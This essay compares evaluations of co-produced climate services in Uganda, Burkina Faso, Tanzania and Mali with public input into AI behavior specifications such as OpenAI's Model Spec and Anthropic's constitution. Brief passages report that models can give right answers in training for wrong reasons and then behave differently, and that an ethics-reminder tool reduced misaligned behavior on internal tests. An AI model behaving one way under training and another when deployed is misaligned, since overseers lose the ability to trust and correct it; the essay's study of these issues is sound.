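# What evaluations of climate services suggest about public input into AI behavior

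## Climate services, co-production and public input into AI behavior

A climate service is climate information prepared and delivered to help someone make a decision. Weather offices, universities, aid agencies and consultancies provide these services to farmers, water managers, health ministries and city planners. Since the 1990s, many providers have stopped designing them alone and have involved the intended users. Researchers call this co-production, meaning that producers and users shape knowledge or a tool together. Companies that build AI systems have recently started doing something that looks similar. They publish written descriptions of how their models should behave, and they ask people outside the company what those descriptions should contain. The climate field has some thirty years of experience with invitations of this kind, compared with about three in the AI field.

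Vaughan and Dessai (2014), in *Climate services for society*, distinguish climate services from weather services. A weather service describes the atmosphere at a given place and time, such as rain in Harare on Thursday. A climate service covers averages, trends and unusual events over periods from a season to a century, and it usually reaches people as a bulletin, a website or a software tool.

A seasonal rainfall forecast for farmers is a typical climate service. It rests on research from the late 1980s, when scientists learned to predict El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall over much of the world. In October, forecasters can tell a farmer that the odds of a dry season have changed, but not whether the coming season will be dry. A common method sorts past seasons into three equally frequent groups (dry, near normal and wet), so without a forecast each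 has a one in three chance. In an El Niño year, the forecast for her district might be 50% dry, 30% near normal and 20% wet.

Suppose she has to choose between two kinds of maize seed, one that ripens early and one that needs a long rainy season but yields more if it gets one. With invented harvests, in tonnes per hectare, her choice looks like this:

| | Early seed | Late seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
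| Dry season | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Near-normal season | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Wet season | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Average without a forecast | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Average with the forecast | 1.37 | 1.26 |

The forecast changes which seed has the better average harvest, from the late seed to the early one. It is therefore useful to a farmer who plants for the best average, although in half of the years with such a forecast the late seed would have yielded more. A poorer farmer, who could not survive a harvest of 0.4 tonnes, plants the early seed every year whatever the forecast, so it makes no difference to her even though its scientific merit is the same.

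### Why forecasters stopped working alone

Between the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and the third in 2009, satellites, supercomputers and better models made climate forecasts far more skillful, but people still had trouble using them. In the literature that Vaughan and Dessai reviewed, providers and users often had weak links or none, and providers did not understand the decisions users faced. The information came in forms that people could not follow or fit into their plans. Sometimes it did harm, because a person who misreads a forecast can take on more risk than before.

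The usability gap is the difference between information that producers think is useful and information that people can and do use. The farmer may be unable to use the seed forecast because it comes out in November, after she has bought her seed, or because it gives total rainfall when she wants to know when the rains will begin. She may also be unable to act on it because the only shop within reach stocks one variety. A better climate model would not fix any of these problems.

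The field responded with co-production, reasoning that providers who do not understand a decision should work with the people who make it. Vaughan and Dessai wrote that services made this way are, "in theory at least", more effective and better suited to users, but that researchers had done relatively little to evaluate climate services of any kind. Eleven years later, *Climate services for our critical decade for climate action* (Heslop, Jacob and Warren, 2025) called co-production crucial for success. It supported this with examples from a conference talk, including a project in which scientists and local people planned the management of tourist beaches. People who practice co-production chose these illustrations, which do not show how a service designed without users would have done in the same places.

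People also sometimes use the word "co-production" too broadly. *Co-production of climate services* (2025), a perspective article by researchers and practitioners, distinguishes it from consultation, describing co-production as a sustained, iterative process that builds relationships and skills and ends in something both sides made. By that standard, a weather office that circulates a finished bulletin for comment has only consulted its users, and the same is true of an AI company that publishes a finished document for comment.

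Much of the later work starts from the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) that efforts to put science to work are more likely to be effective when they make information more salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines these three terms. Information is salient if it is relevant to people's needs and helps them decide. It is credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased and fair and considered the values and interests of the different people concerned. The farmer's forecast is salient if it covers her district and reaches her before she buys seed, and credible if its method has predicted past seasons well. Its legitimacy depends on things she may never see, such as whether the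 forecasters chose its timing and content with only the large estates in mind.

The 2003 wording concerns likelihood, but other authors often turn the claim into a rule that information must have all three qualities or go unused. The claim rested on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on warnings during eruptions. Case studies can show which qualities tended to accompany success, but they are weak evidence that any one of them is indispensable. For example, a farmer may well act on a forecast she wasn't consulted about if the last few forecasts were right.

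The qualities can also work against each other. A forecast for a single valley is more salient to the people who farm there than one for the whole province, but it is less credible because climate models are less reliable at small scales. Bringing more groups into the process makes it fairer but may delay the bulletin past planting time. Cash, Clark and Alcock examined such trade-offs in a companion paper, with cases that include El Niño forecasting in southern Africa.

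### A better product or a fairer share of power

Some people favor co-production because they expect it to make the product more useful. Heslop and colleagues argue that scientists who work with users from the outset will make services that fit their purpose and that people adopt. Others favor co-production because they think people affected by a decision should help make it. *Co-production of climate services* also includes this second aim, and refers to empowering the people climate change hits hardest to take part in decisions about adapting to it.

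A single project can succeed by one aim and fail by the other. Suppose a weather office holds village meetings where the larger landowners do all the talking, and the resulting forecast raises the average harvest. An economist who measured yields would report a success. An anthropologist who counted speakers would report elite capture, meaning that the richer or more powerful members of a group had taken control of a participatory process or of most of its benefits. Both would be right, but the evidence would seem contradictory to a reader who did not know which aim each was assessing. Elite capture is a real risk. *Co-production of climate services* warns that poor co-production can widen gaps in power, in favor of people who already handle technology well.

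Legitimacy matters for both the usefulness of information and the distribution of power. Cash and colleagues argue that fairness matters because it makes information more likely to have an effect. Someone who cares about the distribution of power would want a fair process even if it made the forecast no more useful.

### What a behavior specification is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that have learned to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. After this first stage of training, a model can answer the same question in many ways, and its developer then trains it further to favor some of them. A behavior specification is a written statement of how the model should behave, which the developer uses to guide this further training and evaluate the result. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, while Anthropic, the maker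 of Claude, calls its own a constitution. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world had begun to publish such documents by November 2026, but that there was little independent guidance on how to write one.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec combines a few hard rules, which no user can switch off, with a larger number of defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the right response is to draft the plan, and opening by asking the user to justify the business ethically is a violation. Reasonable people will disagree about that, but OpenAI had to decide one way or the other.

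Anthropic and OpenAI use their documents differently to shape their models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Claude itself produces training material from Anthropic's constitution. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material to make the kinds of answers that ranked high more likely. Claude is therefore the constitution's main reader, and *Claude's Constitution* warns in its preface that the text favors precision over accessibility. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people and leaves out the details of training. It trains models toward the behavior the document describes and tests them on scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible.

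OpenAI's main argument for asking the public is that questions such as the tobacco plan have no single answer everyone can accept, and that a more intelligent model would not end the disagreement. Somebody has to choose the trade-offs, and the company says it does not want control of AI to rest with a few. It also says that a published target lets outsiders tell mistakes from intended behavior, and that outside complaints reveal confusions and odd cases the staff missed. These reasons cover both aims of co-production, a better product and a fairer share of power, and OpenAI does not rank them. The company also has an interest of its own, since in March 2026 it named keeping its "license to operate" among the goals of the Model Spec. Anthropic puts more weight on learning from people who have long thought about character and ethics.

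Both documents change often. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. In August 2026 it revised its guidance on how models should relate to teenagers and treat false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). On October 29 it reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The company invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance it struck (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and saw a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate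 principles with a long document that explains its reasons. It took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models while writing, and describes the result as a living document.

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value or want, such as a workshop, survey, vote or ranking task. A collective input process is an organized attempt to gather many people's views on how an AI model should behave, such as OpenAI's 2025 consultation on the Model Spec. A survey about what people hope to get out of AI is elicitation, but it is a collective input process only if it asks how the model should behave.

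### The input chain

In the input chain, a person's opinion must pass through eight steps before it affects a product: invitation, attendance, speaking, recording, translation, decision, delivery and use. It can be lost at any of them. Real projects are less orderly, since good co-production repeats the steps and one afternoon's meeting may cover four of them. But the remedy depends on where the opinion is lost. For example, paying people's bus fares will not help a project whose organizers never read the notes.

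Organizers choose whom to invite. FRACTAL, a project that ran in eight southern African cities from 2015 to 2021, set out to work with people who make long-lived decisions about water, energy and food, a goal that favors inviting officials and planners. Anthropic began its 2026 dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). The company plans to approach lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions later.

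Attendance covers both who takes part and who stays to the end. Users of climate services often do not have time for a whole project, and officials change jobs partway through. Anyone can answer OpenAI's question about the October Model Spec, but a useful answer requires an evening with a long document, and that alone presumably reduces the number of people who give one.

Speaking covers what the people present manage to express. *Co-production of climate services* cautions that scientists in climate projects can give their own role more weight than practitioners' experience. The format also limits what people can express. The roughly 1,000 Americans who contributed to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) could vote on existing rules for a chatbot or add their own.

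Writing down what people say loses detail even when the note-taker is honest. A farmer who asks whether the rains will stop in January may be recorded in the workshop report as wanting better forecasts. Summaries of large surveys lose detail too. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) highlights one theme, more time for life outside work, and a few individual users.

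Translation turns the record into something a technician can build. In climate work, this often means finding a threshold, such as the rainfall rate that overwhelms a city's sewers, so that modelers know which data and corrections they need. Anthropic's dialogues are an unusually clear example in AI. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked about the mentor who serves as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers turned this idea into a tool that Claude could call in the middle of a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behavior became markedly less frequent on several of the company's internal tests. The researchers do not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause.

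At the decision step, someone with authority accepts or rejects the change. A climate service provider with one budget may have to choose between a general service for many sectors and a specific one for a few, and Heslop and colleagues note that general services tend to be less relevant to each audience. At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company's functions approves the final text. People outside the company can comment but have no vote at this step.

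Delivery puts the decision into the product that people receive. The Red Cross and the International Research Institute for Climate and Society did this with an online map that compares forecasts with local averages in nontechnical language, and offers suggested actions and a help desk of climate scientists. This step is harder for an AI company, which cannot simply write a new rule into the model. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach a conflicting habit, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The delivery gap is the difference between the priorities people expressed and what the finished tool, rule or model does. Both failures at this step and losses earlier in the chain contribute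 to it.

Use means applying a forecast to a decision or having a conversation with a model. A farmer may receive a good forecast in time but be unable to act on it because the shop has only one variety of seed. With AI, the defaults matter most. A business that builds a product on an OpenAI model can change many of them for its customers, so a rule that the public asked for, the company adopted and the model learned may still not apply in a given customer's conversation.

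## Field studies of who attends and who speaks

Projects that involve users usually report how many people came to each meeting, and sometimes how many of them were women or farmers. These numbers measure attendance but not influence, meaning whether what a person said changed the forecast or plan. So some researchers have attended the meetings and recorded the discussions, and one lived for months in the villages a project was meant to serve. Their work covers few places, but it describes in detail the early steps of the input chain, from invitation to recording.

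### Fifteen meetings in Rakai

The most thoroughly recorded meetings took place in Rakai, a drought-prone district of southern Uganda, in September 2005 and March 2006. In *Terms of Change*, Roncoli, Orlove and Kabugo describe how a team of anthropologists, linguists and government meteorologists turned the seasonal forecast into a few sentences of Luganda, the local language, and taped it as a message from the Department of Meteorology. The team played the tape to nine farmers' groups at their regular meetings and asked members to discuss what it meant and how they might use it, without telling them how to hold the discussion. Six groups met in both seasons and three only in March, for a total of 15 meetings, each with 5 to 34 people. Total attendance was 208, which presumably counts people twice if they came in both seasons, and 62.5% of those attending were women.

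The researchers worked through existing groups rather than picking individuals. Rakai was a center of the AIDS epidemic in the 1980s, and the aid organizations that came there encouraged residents to form groups, at first to care for orphans and reduce infection. Many groups later turned to farming and household income. Working through them had advantages, since the members knew each other and had planned to meet anyway. But a farmer who belonged to no group had no place in the meetings, and a project that copied the method in a district without this history might find few groups to visit.

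The team filmed the meetings and transcribed 5,069 turns. A turn is whatever one person says before someone else speaks, even a murmur of assent. They searched the transcripts for talk of change in the weather or climate. Farmers brought up long-term climate change in 8 of the 15 meetings, although the tape covered only the coming season and the researchers never raised the subject. Forty turns were about change of any kind, and the shares of these taken by men and by leaders did not differ significantly from their shares of all turns. Roncoli and colleagues conclude that awareness of climate change was not confined to the men and leaders who might have heard more about it from the media and aid campaigns. Forty turns are too few to detect a modest gap, such as ten percentage points, but they do show that women and ordinary members also talked about change.

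No farmer contradicted a speaker who said the climate was changing. The researchers point out that people in the area avoid criticizing each other in public. Silence at one of these meetings is therefore poor evidence of agreement.

### Speaking and being heard

Counting turns doesn't show whose talk matters in a meeting. *Participation and decision-making at community development meetings* (Kabugo, 2019) analyzes the transcript of one meeting from the same Ugandan research. After the tape ended, the chairman wondered whether the crops would grow, since little rain had fallen and the ground was hard. A woman began to explain what the farmers should do, but a man interrupted to ask what was causing all this. When she carried on, he told her that he had asked "the other gentleman". The chairman answered him, and she never finished her sentence. In a count of turns, her two interrupted remarks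 would count the same as the man's question and the chairman's reply.

But when the chairman asked whether they would plant, she was the first to answer that they would. She argued that seed already in the ground could sprout whenever the rain came. Later, when a man tried to end the discussion, she reopened it by saying that people had always planted in March and asking whether he had ever planted in April. Another woman, who had complained earlier that nothing could survive in the hard lumps of her field, said she would plant too, because she would regret eating the seed if the rain then came.

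Nobody proposed or announced a decision. The meeting ended after someone remarked that hunger was going to shave off their hair, meaning the harvest would be poor, and the others murmured agreement. Kabugo calls this a subtle style of decision-making, in which a group settles on a position without anyone declaring it. An outsider taking minutes might well have written that the group reached no decision, or recorded the chairman's gloom as the general view, and in either case would have left out what the women had argued.

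Observation is the best way to learn how a person loses the floor and how she gets it back, which no questionnaire would reveal. But it can't show how often this happens here, because Kabugo chose the meeting to illustrate a style, and all 15 meetings come from one district, where people had years of practice at meeting in groups.

### Two ideas of taking part

Aid agency facilitators and farmers in Rakai, Uganda, may disagree about how participatory the same meeting was. In *Forms of Participation in Forecast Dissemination and Use*, a presentation on the Ugandan meetings and a set of meetings in Brazil, Peterson, Broad and colleagues compare what advocates of participation expect with what the researchers saw. Advocates expect people to talk, air different opinions and reach a decision, and they hope that individuals will gain power. In Rakai, attending counted as taking part. Farmers expected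 each other to make only positive contributions, and they came partly to reaffirm their connection to the group. They also communicated through where they sat, whom they glanced at and when they clapped or laughed.

The Luganda word for participation comes from a verb for weaving together or sewing a hem. The local style of participation values good manners, respect for rank, and consensus. Ugandan farmers also knew the style that aid organizations and the government had taught them, in which everyone gets a chance to speak and the group votes. Consensus can favor prominent members, because contradicting them is rude. But because the farmers knew both styles, a junior member who was losing under one could appeal to the other, for example by suggesting a vote.

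The facilitator's style also biases who speaks. Roncoli (2006), in *Ethnographic and participatory approaches to research on farmers’ responses to climate predictions*, a review of field studies from several continents, warns that participation built around public speaking favors the prominent and the educated. Villagers of low standing may hold back out of habit or fear of retribution, even when the organizers have made a point of including them. Village-wide meetings can therefore appear to reach consensus while hiding dissent. So asking each person in turn to speak may produce only polite agreement with the chairman.

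People can also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to rank. According to an ethnography that Roncoli cites, the Fulbe, a herding people of West Africa, consider it close to lying to assert something one isn't sure of. A Fulbe herder who says little about next season's rain may simply be careful. Scientists, by contrast, earn trust by putting a number on their uncertainty and explaining how they got it, so when the two groups meet, each can easily come to see the other as unreliable.

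### Who gets an invitation

American researchers began a project in Burkina Faso in 1997 to find out whether farmers could use seasonal forecasts. They tested ways of spreading the forecast in the regions around three towns, Dori, Boulsa and Houndé. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes the region around Dori as traditionally pastoral, the one around Boulsa as a mixture of livestock and food crops, and the one around Houndé as dominated by cash crops. The project held workshops for farmers and later interviewed people who had attended and people who had not.

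Local inequalities and social tensions had kept some groups out of the workshops. About two-thirds of the non-participants the researchers interviewed still received the forecast, either from someone who had attended or through another channel the project used, and almost everyone who received it passed it on. But farmers who had attended were more likely than those who had not to understand that the forecast gave odds and had limits. They were also more likely to act on it, and in a wider range of ways. These differences were statistically significant.

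That is evidence for the workshops, but there is another possible explanation. Well-connected farmers are more likely to be invited, and they may also be better able to use a forecast because they own a plow or have schooling. The interviews cannot separate the effect of what farmers learned at the workshop from the effect of whatever made them likely to attend.

Vocabulary also made the forecast hard for farmers to understand. The project had to explain a weak forecast, in which wet, dry and near-normal seasons were almost equally likely. Its staff asked people to imagine a farmer grabbing a chicken at random from a coop. If the coop holds many more chickens of one color than of the other two, it is easy to guess which color he'll catch, but if the numbers are similar, it is hard. In a later survey, almost half of the participants understood that the odds of the three kinds of season differed,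 but not by much. That is a respectable result for a difficult idea, but more than half had still missed the main point.

Participants also made a worse mistake that was harder to notice. They took a forecast of a drier season to mean a shorter one, since the length of the rainy season largely determines the harvest in that part of the country. Roncoli infers that the farmers thought of rain as a process, while the scientists thought of it as a quantity. A farmer and a forecaster could therefore agree that the coming season looked dry and still expect different conditions.

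Other barriers are more mundane. Somebody has to look after the children and the animals during a workshop, and women often have less time to spare. Peterson and colleagues note that a participatory meeting can exclude users simply because they weren't invited or can't get there. Travel costs rise with the size of the region a forecast covers, and they are highest for the international meetings where many seasonal forecasts begin.

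### Regional Climate Outlook Forums

A Regional Climate Outlook Forum is a meeting at which forecasters from neighboring countries agree on a forecast for the coming season and, in most regions, present it to users. The first took place in southern Africa in September 1997. Twenty years later there were 19 forums, covering nearly every part of the world, and most met once or twice a year. For *Examining the role of user engagement in the regional climate outlook forums*, Daly and Dessai (2018) read the forums' documents, interviewed 25 people and observed a three-day global review of the forums in Guayaquil, Ecuador, in September 2017. Their study is much broader than the one in Rakai, but most of the people they interviewed had set up or run forums, and the meeting they observed was for organizers to compare experiences. It therefore provides more evidence of how organizers see users than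 of what users do at the forums.

The users who came were mostly from national organizations. The Mediterranean forum drew some from whichever country was hosting, and the forums for Asia and for northern Eurasia had no users at all. A review in 2000 found it unclear who the users were, who they should be or what they needed, and the organizers were still discussing these questions at Guayaquil 17 years later. Attendance was limited partly because flying people in from a dozen countries is expensive and funding was intermittent.

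In many forums, the users who attended mainly received the forecast and learned how to interpret it. Elsewhere they also gave feedback, or worked out what the forecast meant for their own field, as health officials in parts of Africa did at separate meetings on malaria. Very few forums treated users as partners whose needs drove the development of new products. The basic format of the forecast was also hard to change. *Flexible forecast presentation overcomes longstanding obstacles to using probabilistic seasonal forecasts*, an article on how the conventions of seasonal forecasting arose, explains that most forums and weather services adopted a subjective process for reaching consensus among different predictions, which usually produces odds for three categories of rainfall. Forecasters have already agreed on those odds by the time a water manager joins for the session on applications and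 can ask what they mean for her reservoir.

There were exceptions. Users in the Greater Horn of Africa asked for new kinds of information, such as seasonal rainfall totals, and the forecasters began to provide them. This is influence in the full sense, because what users said changed the product.

Users were a lower priority at some forums because the forums had other goals. Daly and Dessai identify five goals in all: scientific consensus, engagement with users, training and networking, a usable forecast issued on a regular schedule, and better management of climate risk. The organizers disagreed about which mattered most. Many thought the forums were founded mainly to reach consensus. In the 1990s, universities and foreign agencies had been issuing conflicting forecasts, and national weather services resented outsiders who forecast for their countries. A joint forecast gave the public one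 authoritative source, and every national service helped produce it. One interviewee regarded training and contact between forecasters as the main purpose and the forecast itself as less important. An organizer with that view and a tight budget would see little reason to pay for farmers to attend. Yet many organizers also believed that they needed users to demonstrate the forecast's value and so keep their funding.

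Daly and Dessai argue that bringing smallholders to the regional forums is unlikely to be practical or even desirable, and that national or local meetings suit them better. That seems right, since a regional forecast is too coarse for a decision about one field. They also suggest that forecasters who build a consensus forecast together are already engaged in co-production, even with no conventional users present. This is harder to accept. National weather services are users of a kind, since they use the regional forecast to prepare their own. But if a meeting made up entirely of forecasters counts as co-production, we can no longer infer from the term that anyone outside the profession had a say.

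### Agendas settled beforehand

Sometimes people have a formal say at a meeting, but other participants have already made a deal beforehand. In Ceará, a state in northeastern Brazil, participants meet every year to decide how much water to release from the reservoirs. They look at scenarios for different release rates and vote if they can't reach consensus. This is formally a stronger kind of participation than anything in Rakai, because the meeting makes a binding choice. But Peterson and colleagues found that participants formed coalitions and bargained in pre-meetings, so anyone who came only to the official session, whether to take part or to do research, missed much of the negotiation. In *Participatory processes and climate forecast use*, a later article on the same two countries, Peterson, Broad and colleagues (2009) observe that various groups promote participation as a way to achieve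 efficiency, democracy and equity, although little is known about how it interacts with the society around it.

*The politics of usable knowledge* (Daly and Dilling, 2019) gives the fullest account of a fixed agenda. It follows two projects in Tanzania that had both promised to co-produce climate services. Daly spent 20 months there between 2013 and 2016, including six months in two northern villages where most people are Maasai and live by herding and some farming. She attended 32 meetings, trainings and workshops, and the study also draws on 48 interviews and 13 discussion groups. The British-funded project began by studying how local people lived and what they knew about the weather. The Norwegian-funded one began with a national workshop in Dar es Salaam in May 2014. Of the 67 people at that workshop, 6 represented local government or civil society in the two districts where the program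 would operate.

At the workshop, participants questioned the plan to have a national disaster committee of political appointees steer the program. They thought its membership was too narrow and doubted that it met at the right times. An official of the Tanzania Meteorological Agency closed the discussion by saying that the arrangement was already institutionalized. Daly and Dilling concluded that the agency and WMO had made the decision before the workshop. The committee endorsed its own role in 2014 and then met only once more during the three-year program.

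The British-funded project looked more promising because it set up groups of Maasai experts who forecast the seasons by traditional signs. District officials summoned the experts to a seminar, where the meteorological agency taught them about climate change, wrote down their methods and told them to send in forecasts every three months. The plan was to combine these with the scientific forecast. Daly and Dilling found no evidence that the agency ever used or even acknowledged the experts' forecasts. One Tanzanian scientist said that mixing the two kinds of forecast would mean contradicting themselves. An elder in one of the groups said you can't trust someone who comes once, says he wants to work together and never returns.

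In both projects, the agency did produce a forecast for each district in place of a coarser one. Potential users had long asked for more local detail, and officials were proud of the new forecast. One of the agency's scientists presented it at the British-funded project's final meeting, in March 2015, and tried to sit down, but the audience protested and made him return to the front to take questions. Agricultural advisers from the district told him that the start and end of a rainy season matter most, and the forecast gave only total rainfall. They were plainly able to speak up, but the project was over and it was too late to change anything.

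Daly and Dilling read this episode politically. More local detail could have made the forecast more salient, but they judge that its intended users did not find it so. It did let the agency show donors that it was responsive without opening its credibility or authority to debate. Technical limits may also explain part of the episode. In her review a decade earlier, Roncoli wrote that forecasters' tools could not reliably predict how long a season would last or how the rain would be spread through it. If that was still true in Tanzania, even an agency eager to share power would have had trouble giving the advisers what they wanted. Someone observing the discussion could see that a request went unmet but might miss the reason if nobody mentioned the limits of the computer model.

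The two projects began in very different ways, yet the agency delivered much the same service in both, and in Longido, the district where both operated, officials and residents had difficulty telling the services apart. This rough comparison suggests that control of the product mattered more than how the consultation began. But the same agency controlled the product each time, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if the villagers had controlled the budget, or if neither project had consulted them. *Beyond the talk* (2023), a master's thesis from another part of Tanzania, does not answer these questions either. It draws on interviews and observation of a co-production workshop, and reports that people came to the process with differing assumptions about it. It found no convincing evidence that smallholders were taking up such services in ways that improved their decisions.

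### Meetings that drew people out

Some arrangements brought in people who might otherwise have stayed silent. The Rakai team went to existing groups, spoke the local language and left the discussion open, and women and ordinary members joined in on a subject the researchers had not planned to study. In Tanzania, Daly and her assistants held separate discussions for older women, younger women, older men and younger men, and some mixed ones. In one discussion in Longido, a woman said that national officials considered the ideas of people who had not gone to school unimportant. She might have found that harder to say with the officials present.

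Meeting among neighbors did not remove every constraint on what people said. At a discussion in the village of Arkaria, an older man suggested that the climate was changing because the churches had led people to give up their customary sacrifices. The others laughed nervously, and one man worried that the researchers would write this down and make the village look foolish. People were now considering the researchers' presence before they spoke. Every study of this kind has this problem, because researchers cannot observe how a meeting would have gone without them.

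Other methods require less courage. In one study, researchers gave East African herders 12 stones each and asked them to divide the stones among three piles, for a wet, a normal and a dry season, so nobody had to make a speech or contradict an elder. Most put some stones in every pile, which the researchers took as a sign that they thought in terms of odds. In Zimbabwe, farmers got better at using probabilities as they won and lost repeated games with a spinner mounted on a pie chart. At the workshops in Burkina Faso, however, participants responded better to stories and comparisons than to visual aids and practical exercises. None of these studies ran the same meeting with and without the technique, so the evidence for each technique is limited to what people did when they had the chance to use it.

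Before moving cattle, Maasai families in northern Tanzania send a trusted relative ahead to check for water and pasture. The Norwegian-funded program gave farmers a similar way to check forecasts, through demonstration plots in Kiteto, a district outside the area of Daly's village research. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *‘The rains are different now’* describes how farmers there timed their work on the plots by the forecasts, for example by delaying weeding to keep moisture in the soil when the rains were due to be late. The Climate Centre says the plots built trust in the forecasts, though it is not a neutral source, because it belongs to the movement whose volunteers distributed them. But farmers could judge for themselves by comparing the maize on the plots with their own, without having to speak at a meeting.

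## Program assessments of who benefits

A farmer can plant by a forecast she hears on the radio without ever attending a meeting about it, and farmers who do speak at meetings may have no way to act on the forecast. To learn who benefits, researchers have gone to places where a climate service has run for years and asked who uses it. They have repeatedly found that better-off people gain more. This has several possible causes, each of which calls for a different remedy.

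### What counts as elite capture

In the strict sense, elite capture requires someone to seize a decision or divert a benefit meant for other people. For example, the chairman of a farmers' group would capture the service if he kept the village's only rain gauge and gave the readings only to his relatives.

People also use the term when nobody has taken anything. Some users may be less able to act on the same advice. Everyone in a village might hear the same planting advice on the radio, for example, but only the families with a plow can get their seed into the ground in time. Or the provider may design the service around the users who are easiest to reach. A weather office might write advice only for maize and cotton because the men who grow them live near the road and respond quickly, while most women in the village grow vegetables.

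All three villages could have the same harvests, with the richer men ahead, so data on who gained cannot show which of these things happened. Asking what would have closed the gap helps tell them apart. A new chairman would fix the seizure but would not help a family without a plow. Lending plows would help that family, but not a woman whose crops the advice leaves out.

### Mali's farm weather program

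Mali's rainfall dropped in the late 1960s, and by 1974 the dry years had contributed to a famine across the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. In 1977 two scientists, Kaliba Konaré and Mama Konaté, proposed turning weather data into advice for farmers. The national weather service began a pilot project in 1982 with Swiss funding. Carr, Dinku and colleagues (2014) describe how it worked in *Assessing Mali's Direction Nationale de la Météorologie Agrometeorological Advisory Program*.

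A group of meteorologists, agronomists, farm advisers and broadcasters met about every ten days. They combined rainfall reports with forecasts and sent out advice, mainly by radio. In each participating village, one farmer kept a rain gauge and compared his readings with a sowing calendar, which showed when enough rain had fallen to plant and which variety suited the date. For later planting dates, the calendar recommended varieties with a shorter cycle (the time from sowing to harvest), since slower ones might not ripen before the rains stopped.

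The program's staff began by asking farmers what they wanted. Farmers said they wanted to know when the rains would start and end, how much would fall, and how it would be spread over the season. Staff later visited representative farmers three times a year and held evaluation workshops every two years from 1993 to 2005. They added products as farmers requested them, including the odds that the next ten days of rain would meet a crop's needs.

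The pilot involved 16 farmers in four villages. Each farmer worked one plot by the advice and another by traditional signs, such as the arrival of certain birds or the movement of termites. The program reported that millet and sorghum yields were 25–30% higher with the advice in the south of the country and 40–60% higher in the north. Comparing two plots worked by the same farmer was a good idea because it removes differences in wealth and skill between farmers. But a farmer who knows which plot the visitors have come to see may weed it more carefully. The staff had also picked the area partly because it was near the capital and its farmers already cooperated with the agencies involved. It is hard to tell from these results what a poorer household in a remote district would do with the same advice.

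The program grew anyway, because neighboring villages were asking for rain gauges and the country was short of food. The weather service eventually claimed more than 700 participating villages, although no complete list seems to have existed. When the Swiss funding ended in 2005, the Malian government took over the cost.

By then the program was well known abroad. WMO called it highly innovative and said it was the first in Africa to have a national weather service give climate advice directly to rural communities. CCAFS's *Climate information*, an article from an international research program on climate and farming, credited it with bumper crops among farmers whose neighbors struggled through the same dry spells. WRI's *Increasing Food Security* presented it as a model of adaptation to climate change. At a workshop in Dakar in 2011, Malian officials reported yield gains of 20–60%, and several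 other Sahelian countries wanted programs of their own. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) then paid for the first independent study of its effects on farms since the pilot.

### What the 15% measures

The assessors had no baseline data. In February and March 2012 they visited 18 villages that had taken part in the program and 18 that had not. Each of the second group was similar in size to its partner village and 10 to 20 kilometers away from it. In every village they worked separately with senior men, junior men, senior women and junior women, and let each community decide who counted as senior. They held 144 group discussions and 720 individual interviews. To avoid prompting people, the interviewers asked about crops and hardships first and brought up the weather program only at the end, if the farmer had not mentioned it.

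Several of the 18 program villages had dropped out, usually because the gauge had broken or the farmer who read it had died or moved. In the villages where the program was still running, Carr and colleagues counted people as likely users if they said they followed the advice and could describe how the program worked. They sorted the villages into four zones by the crops people grew. In three zones, likely users made up no more than 20% of any group of men, and less than 15% of most groups. The men's rate was much higher in the fourth zone, but that figure came from a single village. Women's use was lower nearly everywhere, and in two zones the assessors found no women using the advice.

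This appears to be the origin of the figure in the best-known publication on the program, *Really effective (for 15% of the men)* (Carr and Onzere, 2018). The 15% is roughly the largest share of men in a typical village with a working rain gauge who could be expected to have both used the advice and understood where it came from. It is not a gain in yield or the share of Malian men who benefited.

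The 15% figure is also less certain than it looks. Only ten of the villages in the analysis still had a working program, and the assessors interviewed about five people from each group in each village, so the figure represents about 15 of 100 men. For senior men in a zone with two active villages, one person more or less would change the rate by ten percentage points. In 2014 Carr and colleagues thought that use was highest where rainfall was lowest, but that pattern depended heavily on the zone with one active village. After more fieldwork, USAID's final report, *Assessing Mali's L'agence Nationale De La Météorologie's (Mali Meteo) Agrometeorological Advisory Program*, described nearly the opposite pattern, with use lowest in the marginal environments, where people might be expected to need the advice most. The main result did not change. In most communities, fewer than 20% of those with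 access used the advice.

The definition of a user may also miss some people who benefited. One farmer in charge of a rain gauge told the assessors that he followed the advice but did not announce it to the village, because "that would be too much". His neighbors could see when he planted and do the same, and if the forecast failed they could not blame him. A neighbor who copied him would have gained from the program without being able to explain it. A senior man also often decides what a whole household plants, so one user can affect several people's fields. For both reasons, the share of farmland that the advice influenced could be well above 15%, though nobody has measured it.

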